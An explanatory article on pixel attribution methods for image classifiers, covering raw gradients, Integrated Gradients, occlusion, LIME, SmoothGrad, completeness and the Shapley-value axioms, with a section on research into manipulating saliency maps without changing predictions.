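# Path, gradient, perturbation and surrogate methods for attributing image classifications to pixels

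## What does it mean for a pixel to contribute to a prediction?

Attribution assigns each input of a model a number meant to express how much that input contributed to the model's output on a single example. For an image classifier, the inputs are pixels, and the numbers, displayed as an image, form a saliency map. Researchers use these maps to judge whether a network that labels a photograph "dog" relied on the dog or on its surroundings. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) investigated this question by covering parts of photographs with a grey square. Four families of methods produce saliency maps: raw gradients, path methods, perturbation methods and local surrogates. They define "contributed" differently, so two maps of the same prediction can disagree even when neither contains a mistake.

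### Scores, gradients, baselines and masks

A classifier receives an image as an array of numbers. The network of Zeiler and Fergus, for example, takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, or 150,528 numbers. Each number is an intensity, commonly from 0 for black to 255 for full brightness, though many programs rescale it to between 0 and 1.

The last layer of the network computes one score for every class it knows, a thousand of them in the case of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. This unnormalised score is the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, its probability is

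$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}.$$

An attribution explains one number, the target score, which is either the logit or the probability of a chosen class. The choice matters because the probability depends on every logit. Suppose a network has two classes, cat and dog, with logits 2 and 0, so the probability of "cat" is 0.88. Changing one patch of the image lowers the dog logit to −2 but leaves the cat logit at 2. The probability of "cat" rises to 0.98, so the patch affects the cat probability but not the cat logit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred logits when they generated images to maximise a class's score, because an optimiser can raise a probability just by lowering the other classes' logits.

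The gradient is the collection of derivatives of the target score with respect to each input number. For the $i$-th number it is

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} = \lim_{h \to 0} \frac{S_c(x + h e_i) - S_c(x)}{h},$$

where $x$ is the image and $e_i$ is an array with 1 at position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. If the derivative at some pixel is 0.3, raising that pixel's intensity by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.003. Nudging the inputs one at a time would take 150,528 extra runs of the network. Backpropagation, the procedure that also trains the network, avoids this: as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains, one forward pass and one backward pass yield the derivatives for all pixels together.

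Some methods also need a baseline, a reference image that stands for the absence of information. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) justify using one by arguing that people assign blame by comparing an outcome with what would have happened without the supposed cause. They consider a black image the natural choice for object recognition. Other common choices are the average of the training images, a real image from the training data, or a blurred copy of the input image. What an all-zero baseline represents depends on the network's preprocessing. Zeiler and Fergus, for example, subtract the average training image from every input, so in a network with that preprocessing an array of zeros represents the average image rather than a black one.

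A mask records how much of each pixel to keep. It is an array of values from 0 to 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it. With a mask $m$ and a baseline $x'$, the altered image has the value

$$m(u)\,x(u) + (1 - m(u))\,x'(u)$$

at each location $u$. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, use this formula with an average colour or random noise as the replacement. They also use a blur whose strength at each pixel depends on the mask.

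### Sensitivity, share and removal effect

"Contribution" can refer to any of three quantities. Sensitivity is the derivative just defined, the change in the target score per unit change in a pixel's intensity. A pixel's share is its portion of the difference $S(x) - S(x')$ between the scores of the image and the baseline. The removal effect is the drop in the score from replacing one pixel or region and leaving the rest of the image unchanged.

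An example with money shows how far apart they can lie. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, consider a model that predicts a person's total capital after ten years from two investments:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2.$$

Suppose the first is a savings account holding 100,000 dollars and the second is a 1,000-dollar stake in a start-up. The bank also pays a 5,000-dollar bonus to anyone who holds both, which makes this case slightly harder than the original. The account is predicted to grow to 105,000 dollars and the stake to 10,000, so the total predicted capital is 105,000 + 10,000 + 5,000 = 120,000 dollars.

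| Quantity | Unit | Savings account | Start-up stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | dollars of final capital per dollar invested | 1.05 | 10 |
| Share, compared with investing nothing | dollars of final capital | 107,500 | 12,500 |
| Removal effect | dollars of final capital | 110,000 | 15,000 |

The start-up stake matters almost ten times as much as the savings account when measured by sensitivity, but the savings account matters more than eight times as much as the stake when measured by share. Sensitivities help a person decide where to invest one more dollar, while shares explain where the 120,000 dollars came from.

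The removal effects rank the two investments in the same order as the shares, but they add up to 125,000 dollars, which is more than the total. Closing either account forfeits the bonus, so both removal effects include it. Shares must add up to the total, a property called completeness, so they need a rule for dividing the bonus. The table splits it evenly, which is reasonable but not required by the model. Without the bonus, each investment's share would equal its removal effect.

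The shares also depend on the comparison. If the comparison is with a customer who has only the savings account, the difference to explain is 15,000 dollars. All of it goes to the start-up stake, and the savings account, which holds 100,000 dollars, gets a share of zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make the same point with the product $x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients (IG), the best-known path method, gives each input one half. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first input nothing and the second everything. Both answers are correct for their baselines. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, so a study should report its assumptions along with the map.

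Sensitivity is measured in units of the target score per unit of pixel intensity, while shares and removal effects are measured in units of the target score itself. Rewriting the same image on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255 therefore multiplies every sensitivity by 255, although the network's prediction, the shares and the removal effects do not change. In IG, a pixel's share depends on how much the pixel differs from its reference value, so under a black baseline a black pixel gets a share of exactly zero, however steeply the score would respond to brightening it. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a comparison of attribution methods on synthetic and climate images, calls this the "ignorant to zero input" issue and warns that a zero value can still matter to a prediction.

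The measured effect of removing pixels depends on how many are removed at once. When Ancona and colleagues covered an image with grey squares of different sizes, the resulting map focused on the main subject only for the larger squares. The effect of removing a region is therefore not, in general, the sum of the effects of removing each of its pixels separately.

Researchers disagree about whether a prediction's sensitivity to a pixel counts as that pixel's contribution. Simonyan and colleagues introduced their gradient maps with a linear classifier, in which each pixel has a fixed weight, and considered it easy to see that the size of the weight defines the pixel's importance. Fong and Vedaldi used the same classifier to argue the opposite. Its gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every image, so it cannot show what was salient in a particular one. *Toward Understanding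 the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) supports their view. In its regression example, the gradient gave inputs with linear effects a relevance close to one whatever their values, and the paper concludes that plain gradients are unsuitable for explaining effects on an individual prediction.

That seems right if the question is what produced the present score, but sensitivity is useful when people want to know what would change an output. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) treats the gradient as the counterpart of adjoint sensitivity, a long-standing technique in weather forecasting that traces a forecast quantity back to the initial conditions. The paper evaluates the gradient separately from attribution methods.

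The field's terminology obscures these differences. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity "local attribution" and effects relative to a baseline "global attribution". *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a paper on language models, distinguishes "sensitivity" from "saliency" and uses "saliency" only for the effect on the prediction, whereas Simonyan and colleagues called the gradient itself a "saliency map". That term now commonly covers the output of all four families, so a reader cannot tell from the label which quantity a map shows.

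### The four families

Raw gradient maps display the derivative of the target score with respect to each pixel. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009, journal version 2010), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues used the gradient of a class probability as the explanation and tested it on handwritten digits and on chemical compounds that may cause mutations. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to a deep network for ImageNet. They used the gradient of the logit and displayed its largest absolute value across the three colour channels at each pixel.

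Perturbation methods change part of the input and record what happens to the score. Baehrens and colleagues knew of two methods from 2008 that left out sets of features. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus applied the approach to deep image networks with occlusion. This method slides a grey square over the photograph and records the probability of the correct class at each position. In one photograph, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and if a ball remained in view the network predicted "tennis ball" instead.

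A local surrogate is a simple, readable model that approximates the classifier near one image. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME greys out random sets of superpixels, which are small patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on the altered images.

Path methods followed in 2017, when Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients (IG). IG averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image, then multiplies that average by the difference between the image and the baseline. This avoids the problem of saturation, where the gradient vanishes because the score has levelled off, even though the pixel mattered.

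In the same year, Fong and Vedaldi introduced meaningful perturbation, a perturbation method that learns a mask by gradient descent instead of trying a fixed set of squares. It searches for the smallest deletion that makes the target score drop sharply.

Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation build their maps from a network's internal layers and appear here only for comparison.

| Method | What it estimates | Access to the model | Typical cost for one image |
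|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | sensitivity | gradients | one forward and one backward pass |
| Occlusion | removal effect | outputs only | one forward pass per position of the square |
| LIME | fitted effect of keeping a superpixel | outputs only | about 5,000 forward passes |
| IG | share | gradients | 20 to 300 gradient evaluations |
| Meaningful perturbation | smallest region with a large removal effect | gradients | about 300 gradient evaluations |

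These counts are rough, and a gradient evaluation takes more computation than a forward pass because it also includes a backward pass. The figure for IG is the number of steps that Sundararajan and colleagues found sufficient to approximate the integral to within 5%. The count for occlusion varies most. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a square 32 pixels wide that moves 8 pixels at a time takes 625 positions, while replacing each pixel separately takes 50,176. Ancona and colleagues mention a perturbation method that could take hours for a single image. When LIME appeared, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that it took around 10 minutes to explain each prediction of Inception, a large image network from Google. Faster hardware has since shortened these times, but it does not change the number of evaluations.

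The methods differ in how much access to the model they need, and these differences don't follow the families. Occlusion and LIME need only a score, so they work even on a commercial service that returns nothing else. Fong and Vedaldi describe their method as model-agnostic, and it doesn't require knowledge of the network's architecture, but its optimisation has to differentiate the score with respect to the mask. A researcher who can only submit images and read probabilities can therefore run occlusion as published but not Fong and Vedaldi's method, though both are perturbation methods, and has no direct way to compute a raw gradient or an IG map.

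## What does a raw gradient map measure, and what does it miss?

A raw gradient map shows how strongly the target score responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues derived it by replacing the network, in the neighbourhood of one image, with a linear function. Let $x_0$ be the image and $\delta$ a small change to it. The first-order Taylor expansion of the target score $S$ is

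$$S(x_0 + \delta) \approx S(x_0) + \sum_i w_i\,\delta_i, \qquad w_i = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x_0}.$$

This approximation treats the network as a linear classifier whose weights $w_i$ are the gradient. A large weight means a small change to that pixel is enough to move the score, and Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object. The approximation may be inaccurate for large changes, such as painting a pixel black, because the terms it leaves out grow faster than the change $\delta$.

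### From derivatives to a picture

At each pixel, the map of Simonyan and colleagues keeps only the largest absolute derivative among the three colour channels:

$$M_{ij} = \max_c |w_{ijc}|,$$

where $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position and $c$ its colour channel. A pixel with derivatives of 0.2 for red, −0.5 for green and 0.1 for blue therefore gets a brightness of 0.5. The map no longer shows that more green would lower the score.

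Whether losing the sign matters depends on the images. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that absolute values gave clearer maps on ImageNet, where a ball may be darker or brighter than its background. The sign is useful in MNIST, where handwritten digits are always white on black. They also capped the values at about the 99th percentile, because a few extreme derivatives can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

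Simonyan and colleagues tested whether their maps could locate objects by entering the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, which required a box around each object. Their method was wrong on 46.4% of the test images when allowed five guesses, compared with 29.9% for the winner. That is respectable for a network trained only on class labels, without any boxes. However, the result also depended on a colour-based segmentation program. A map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object, so the program extended the bright regions to the rest of it.

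### Saturation

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate saturation with a network that has one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

ReLU, a standard component of image networks, returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. The score rises with $x$ until $x$ reaches 1 and then stays at 1.

| $x$ | Score | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
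| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The score is 1 at $x = 2$ and 0 at $x = 0$, but the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero. In an image network, the output of a fur detector can level off in the same way when the image contains ample evidence of fur. Changing a single hair then has no effect on the output, so the fur appears dark in the gradient map.

Softmax causes a milder form of saturation when the target score is a probability. With two classes, the derivative of the first class's probability $P$ is

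$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial x_i} = P(1-P)\left(\frac{\partial S_1}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial S_2}{\partial x_i}\right).$$

The factor $P(1-P)$ is 0.25 when $P$ is 0.5 and about 0.001 when $P$ is 0.999. It shrinks all the derivatives equally, so a map rescaled to its own maximum looks the same. In practice, though, noise can obscure derivatives this small. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that gradients of the training loss also approach zero for confident predictions, and become so small that random effects of training can dominate them.

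### The linear-classifier objection and gradient times input

Fong and Vedaldi's objection to gradient maps applies to a linear classifier, which never saturates. Suppose the classifier has three pixels, weights of 4, 1 and −2, and no constant term. The image (1, 0, 0) scores 4 entirely because of its first pixel, and the image (0, 1, 0) scores 1 entirely because of its second. The gradient map, which shows the absolute values of the weights, is (4, 1, 2) for both, so it highlights the first pixel of the second image even though that pixel is black.

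Fong and Vedaldi trace the problem to the kind of change that the Taylor expansion considers. It lets the image move in any direction, and in a linear model the effect of a move doesn't depend on its starting point. They consider it more natural to study deletions. If a mask $m$ multiplies the image, the derivative of the score with respect to the mask, taken where the mask keeps everything, is

$$\left.\frac{\partial S(m \odot x)}{\partial m_i}\right|_{m=1} = x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i},$$

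where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. This is gradient times input. It gives (4, 0, 0) for the first image and (0, 1, 0) for the second, which are the exact contributions to the two scores.

For a linear classifier without a constant term, the products always add up to the score. The same holds for the logits of a ReLU network that has no bias terms (the constants that each layer normally adds), because doubling every pixel value then doubles the logit. But a correct total does not rule out saturation. The function

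$$g(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

returns the smaller of two non-negative inputs. At (2, 1) the score is 1, and gradient times input assigns 0 to the first input and 1 to the second. The total is right, yet setting the first input to zero would also reduce the score to zero. Multiplying by the image repairs the linear case and leaves saturation where it was.

Multiplying the gradient by the input gives black pixels zero attribution if black has the value 0, as IG does with a black baseline. Smilkov and colleagues note that a black ball on a white background therefore never shows up in the map. A sharp edge in the photograph can also create an edge in the map where the gradient has none, which makes the map look more precise than it is.

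Multiplying the gradient by the input makes the map depend on how the image is encoded. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that make identical predictions on MNIST digits, one reading pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their raw gradients are identical, but their gradient-times-input maps differ because a pixel with value 0 gets no attribution. Those pixels are the black background in the first encoding and the white strokes in the second.

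### Why gradient maps look noisy, and what SmoothGrad does

Gradient maps of deep networks are usually grainy, with bright pixels scattered over the object and the background. Smilkov and colleagues allow that the network may really rely on these pixels, but they also propose that the graininess arises because the derivatives fluctuate sharply when the image changes by amounts too small to see. A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces, and its gradient can jump wherever two pieces meet.

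To check this, they gradually changed an image by a tiny random amount and tracked the derivatives with respect to one pixel's three colour values. The first and last images looked the same to a person, and the network classified every image in between correctly. But the three derivatives changed considerably, even relative to the largest derivative in the image.

A one-dimensional score shows how this can happen:

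$$S(x) = x + 0.001 \sin(1000x).$$

The sine term never changes the score by more than 0.001, but the derivative is $1 + \cos(1000x)$, which swings between 0 and 2 as $x$ moves by about 0.003. Srinivas and Fleuret use a similar sine wave to show that two models with nearly equal losses can have very different gradients.

SmoothGrad averages out these swings. It adds random noise to the image $n$ times and averages the resulting maps:

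$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Here $M$ is the gradient map and each $\varepsilon_k$ is an array of Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. In the sine example, the average of fifty samples with a $\sigma$ of 0.1 is typically within 0.1 of 1, the slope of the overall trend.

Smilkov and colleagues recommend a $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the range between the image's darkest and brightest values. They saw little improvement beyond 50 samples, so a map takes about 50 forward and backward passes. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses similar settings, with about 50 samples and noise of 5% to 20%.

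Smilkov and colleagues compared maps for 200 random images by eye, because they had no correct maps to check against, and judged SmoothGrad maps consistently more coherent than raw gradients or Integrated Gradients. A map that looks more coherent to a person may not be more faithful to the network. Their explanation of the noise was also a conjecture, and researchers still treat the noise differently. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a paper on weather forecasting, attributes it to "shattered gradients", gradients that vary strongly from point to point in networks with ReLUs. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* leaves open whether the noise reflects real features of the model.

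With enough samples, SmoothGrad computes the gradient of a blurred score, the average score over noisy copies of the image. This differs from the sensitivity at the image itself, and it still misses saturation when the flat region is wide. For the one-ReLU network at $x = 2$, with 20% noise on a range from 0 to 2, fewer than 1 sample in 100 falls below 1, where the gradient is not zero, so the expected value of the map is about 0.006.

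Some noisy copies are also not valid images. If a pixel is already white, half of the copies make it brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that such copies add their own noise to nearly every SmoothGrad map, in a proportion of up to about 12.6%.

Another way to get cleaner maps is adversarial training, in which a network learns from images slightly altered to make it fail. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) shows a noisy gradient map for a normally trained ResNet50, a common convolutional network, and sparse maps for adversarially trained versions. According to the paper, the maps are sparse because the training acts as a penalty on the sum of the absolute derivatives. This suggests that the noise comes at least partly from the function the network has learned. Retraining therefore produces a different network with a different map,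 rather than a cleaner map of the original network.

### Changing the map without changing the prediction

If gradients vary sharply between neighbouring images, someone can alter an image's map without changing the prediction. The function $g$ above, which returns the smaller of its two inputs, is a simple example. Its score is 1 at both (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01), but its gradient is (0, 1) at the first point and (1, 0) at the second, so changing each input by 0.01 moves the entire map from one pixel to the other.

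Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for this effect in SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, using 512 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. They first randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by 8. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels remained in the top 1,000, whether the map came from raw gradients, Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT. This measure is strict, since two unrelated rankings of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image would share only about 2% of their top 1,000. Ghorbani and colleagues also report that the noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps.

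An attack that repeatedly adjusted the image to displace the map's centre disrupted the map far more than noise of the same size did. In a photograph of a trailer truck, a targeted version of the attack moved the map's focus to a cloud above the truck. None of the attacks changed the predicted label. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new map in advance. They adjusted an image by gradient descent to minimise

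$$\|h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|S(x_{\text{adv}}) - S(x)\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the map, $h^t$ the desired map, $x_{\text{adv}}$ the altered image and $S$ the full list of the network's outputs. The constant $\gamma$ sets how strictly those outputs must stay the same. For each explanation method they attacked 100 images on VGG-16, another convolutional network. They could give a photograph of a dog the map of a cat, with hardly any visible change to the photograph. Every classification stayed the same, and the median change in the outputs was of the order of 0.001.

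Their explanation is geometric. All images with the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot without changing the score. This suggests that smoothing the bends would help, and replacing each ReLU with a rounded version when computing the map did make manipulation much harder. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but took more computation.

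Changing the model can also change a logit's gradient map without changing any predicted probability. Srinivas and Fleuret observe that softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit has no effect on the probabilities. For example, adding ten times the top-left pixel's value to every logit raises the "cat" logit's derivative at that pixel by 10 but leaves all probabilities the same for every image. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates such a change on the VGG19 network. The altered network's logit heatmaps consistently highlighted the upper left corner, while its probability heatmaps did not change. These heatmaps were computed at the last convolutional layer, not at the pixels, but the same algebra applies.

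Using probabilities avoids this trick but doesn't make the gradient unique. Photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel arrays, and a gradient also includes derivatives in directions that lead out of that part. If two pixels are equal in every image of a dataset, the scores $x_1$ and $6x_1 - 5x_2$ agree on every image, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (6, −5). *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) relies on a general theorem of this kind, under which a model's designer can freely choose the derivatives in those outward directions.

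Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients. Their algebra shows that such a gradient can be arbitrary, but doesn't establish that this happens in untampered networks. To explain why ordinary networks produce recognisable maps, they hypothesise that the logits also contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, training that strengthened this implicit model gave clearer gradient maps, and training that weakened it gave noisier ones. If they are right, a recognisable outline in a gradient map may reflect what the class looks like rather than what the network used to distinguish it from other classes.

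Most of these experiments used convolutional networks. Many newer vision models are transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *eXIAA*, attacked the gradient maps of one model of each kind, the convolutional ResNet-18 and the transformer ViT-B/16. Their attack needs only the model's predictions and maps. It finds the second most likely class, takes an image that the model confidently assigns to that class, and faintly blends that image's most salient pixels into the original. The attack changed the maps more than random noise did while largely preserving the predicted probabilities. It worked better on the transformer.

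Indirect evidence also comes from CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) altered ImageNet photographs so that the regions highlighted most in CLIP's saliency maps before and after had an overlap score of only 0.45 to 0.55, where 1 means identical. No probability changed by more than 0.004. On another dataset, Flickr30k, the overlap stayed between 0.73 and 0.87. The maps in this experiment measured the similarity between image patches and a text, so the result concerns saliency maps in general more than raw gradients.

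Defences for transformers are less well tested than attacks on them. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) combines adversarial training with smoothing inside the network to make gradient maps more stable, but tests this only on convolutional networks and mid-sized datasets.

### An exact answer about very small changes

Ghorbani and colleagues defend the gradient even though their own results show that its maps can be unstable. They argue that the maps of the original and altered photographs differ because the network's sensitivity differs between the two images, and that each map describes that sensitivity correctly.

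The defence is sound, but only for changes small enough for the linear approximation to hold. For $g$ at (1.01, 1), the gradient correctly predicts that lowering the first input by 0.005 has no effect. It also predicts no effect from lowering that input by 0.5, but this reduces the score to 0.51. A person who asks whether the network used the dog or the grass is usually asking about larger changes like the second.

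The zero gradient of the one-ReLU network is also correct, since no small change to the input affects the score at $x = 2$. The gradients between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ show how the score rose from 0 to 1, and Integrated Gradients includes them in its average.

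## How do path methods divide a score among pixels?

A path method gradually changes the baseline into the image and records how much each pixel's change moves the score along the way. With a black baseline and the simplest path, the image fades in from black.

### The path integral and Integrated Gradients

Let $\gamma(t)$ be the partly changed image at time $t$, with $\gamma(0) = x'$ the baseline and $\gamma(1) = x$ the image. In a short time $dt$, pixel $i$ changes by $\gamma_i'(t)\,dt$. Multiplying this change by the derivative of the target score $S$ gives the part of the score's change that comes from pixel $i$. The pixel's attribution is the sum of these parts over the whole path:

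$$A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt.$$

Each choice of path gives a different path method. IG uses the straight line $\gamma(t) = x' + t(x - x')$. Every pixel then changes at the constant rate $x_i - x'_i$, which moves outside the integral:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\,dt.$$

IG attributions can be negative. For a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, IG gave negative attributions to the interiors of lesions and positive ones to their edges. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that the network relied on the edges.

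Completeness follows from the chain rule, which splits the rate of change of the score along the path into one term per pixel:

$$\frac{d}{dt}S(\gamma(t)) = \sum_i \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\,\gamma_i'(t).$$

Integrate both sides from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes $S(\gamma(1)) - S(\gamma(0))$, the difference between the scores of the image and the baseline. The right side becomes the sum of the attributions, so

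$$\sum_i A_i = S(x) - S(x').$$

The proof never uses the fact that the path is straight. Every path distributes the same total, but different paths can distribute it differently.

### Checking the number of steps

A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a finite number of points. For the one-ReLU function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, with input 2 and baseline 0, four steps with the gradient taken at the middle of each give:

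| $t$ | $x$ | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.375 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.625 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 0.875 | 1.75 | 0 |

The mean gradient is 0.5. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals $f(2) - f(0)$.

Four steps give the exact answer here because the kink at $x = 1$ falls on the boundary between two steps. The formula that Sundararajan and colleagues published uses the gradient at the end of each step instead. With five steps, those points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at only two of them, so the formula returns 0.8. It returns 0.96 with 25 steps and 0.99 with 101.

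Completeness makes it possible to detect this error without knowing the correct attributions. The attributions must add up to $S(x) - S(x')$, which can be computed with two forward passes. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check the sum and add steps if it doesn't match. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear.

The check covers only the total, so errors in individual attributions can cancel. For example, for the score $f(x_1) - f(x_2)$ at (2, 2) with baseline (0, 0), the exact attributions are 1 and −1, but five steps of the published formula give 0.8 and −0.8. Both pairs add up to zero, the correct total, so the approximation passes the check. Doubling the number of steps and comparing the two maps pixel by pixel is a stricter test. Neither test shows whether the baseline or the path was a sensible choice.

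### Networks with kinks

The completeness proof needs derivatives along the path, and ReLU networks have kinks where derivatives don't exist. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that a continuous score with derivatives almost everywhere is enough. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point to a counterexample, Cantor's staircase, which is a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Integrating the derivative therefore gives 0 instead of 1.

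Lerma and Lucas prove completeness under two conditions. The score must be Lipschitz continuous, which means that it never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the distance moved. It must also have derivatives at almost every point of the path. Common image networks meet the first condition but can fail the second, because a path can run along a kink. For example, the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has no partial derivatives anywhere on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

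Software returns an answer anyway, usually by setting the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0. IG then gives (0, 1) if a program computes the maximum as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, but (1, 0) if it computes the same maximum as $x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) show in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that IG does not depend on such conventions when the path spends no time on kinks. They replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation. As the approximation improves, the IG attributions of the smoothed network approach those of the original.

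### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues derived IG from axioms, properties that they thought any attribution method should have. They chose this approach because they could not think of an experiment that would separate an attribution method's faults from the network's faults, or from the effects of feeding the network unnatural images.

| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the image and the baseline differ in one pixel and have different scores, that pixel's attribution is not zero. | The one-ReLU function rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$, so its input must get some credit. |
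| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | A pixel that never affects the score gets zero. | A network crops the border off every photograph, so the border pixels get zero. |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input have the same attributions. | One program computes $2x$ and another $x + x$. |
| Linearity | The attributions for a weighted sum of scores are the weighted sum of the separate attributions. | A pixel gets 0.4 in one network and 0.2 in another, so it gets 0.3 for the average of their logits. |
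| Completeness | The attributions add up to $S(x) - S(x')$. | The image scores 0.9 and the black image 0.1, so the attributions add up to 0.8. |
| Symmetry | If swapping two pixels never changes the score, and the two are equal in the image and equal in the baseline, they get equal attributions. | The score depends only on $x_1 + x_2$, the image is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). |

IG satisfies all six wherever its integral exists. The raw gradient fails sensitivity (a), since it gives the input of the one-ReLU function zero.

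Implementation invariance rules out some well-known alternatives. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

The inner expressions differ when $x_1$ is below 1, but the outer ReLU then returns zero in both networks, so the outputs always agree. At (3, 1), with baseline (0, 0), both networks have a score of 1. Along the straight path, the score stays at zero until the halfway point, after which the gradient is (1, −1). IG therefore gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass contributions backwards through the layers, give different attributions for the two networks.

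### Cost sharing and the Shapley value

Most of these axioms come from the economics of cost sharing. In a cost-sharing problem, several customers use a common facility, and the cost of running it depends on how much each of them demands. A cost-sharing rule sets what each customer pays. The rule becomes an attribution method when the target score replaces the cost, pixel values replace the demands, and the baseline replaces zero demand. IG then corresponds to a rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974.

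The Aumann–Shapley rule extends the older Shapley value, which works with whole inputs instead of gradual changes. Begin at the baseline and switch the inputs to their values in the image one at a time, crediting each input with the change in the score when it switches. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all $n!$ orders of the $n$ inputs. Let $N$ be the set of inputs, and let $v(K)$ be the score when the inputs in a set $K$ have their image values and the others have their baseline values. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

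$$\phi_i = \sum_{K \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|K|!\,(n - |K| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(K \cup \{i\}) - v(K)\big).$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $K$ switch before $i$.

The Aumann–Shapley rule extends this by dividing every input into infinitely many tiny units that arrive in a thoroughly mixed order. *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (2023) describes each stage as a perfect sample containing a proportion $t$ of all the players. At that stage every pixel has covered the same fraction $t$ of its distance from the baseline, so the image is $x' + t(x - x')$. The rule credits each arriving unit with the gradient at that image, and the sum of these credits is IG.

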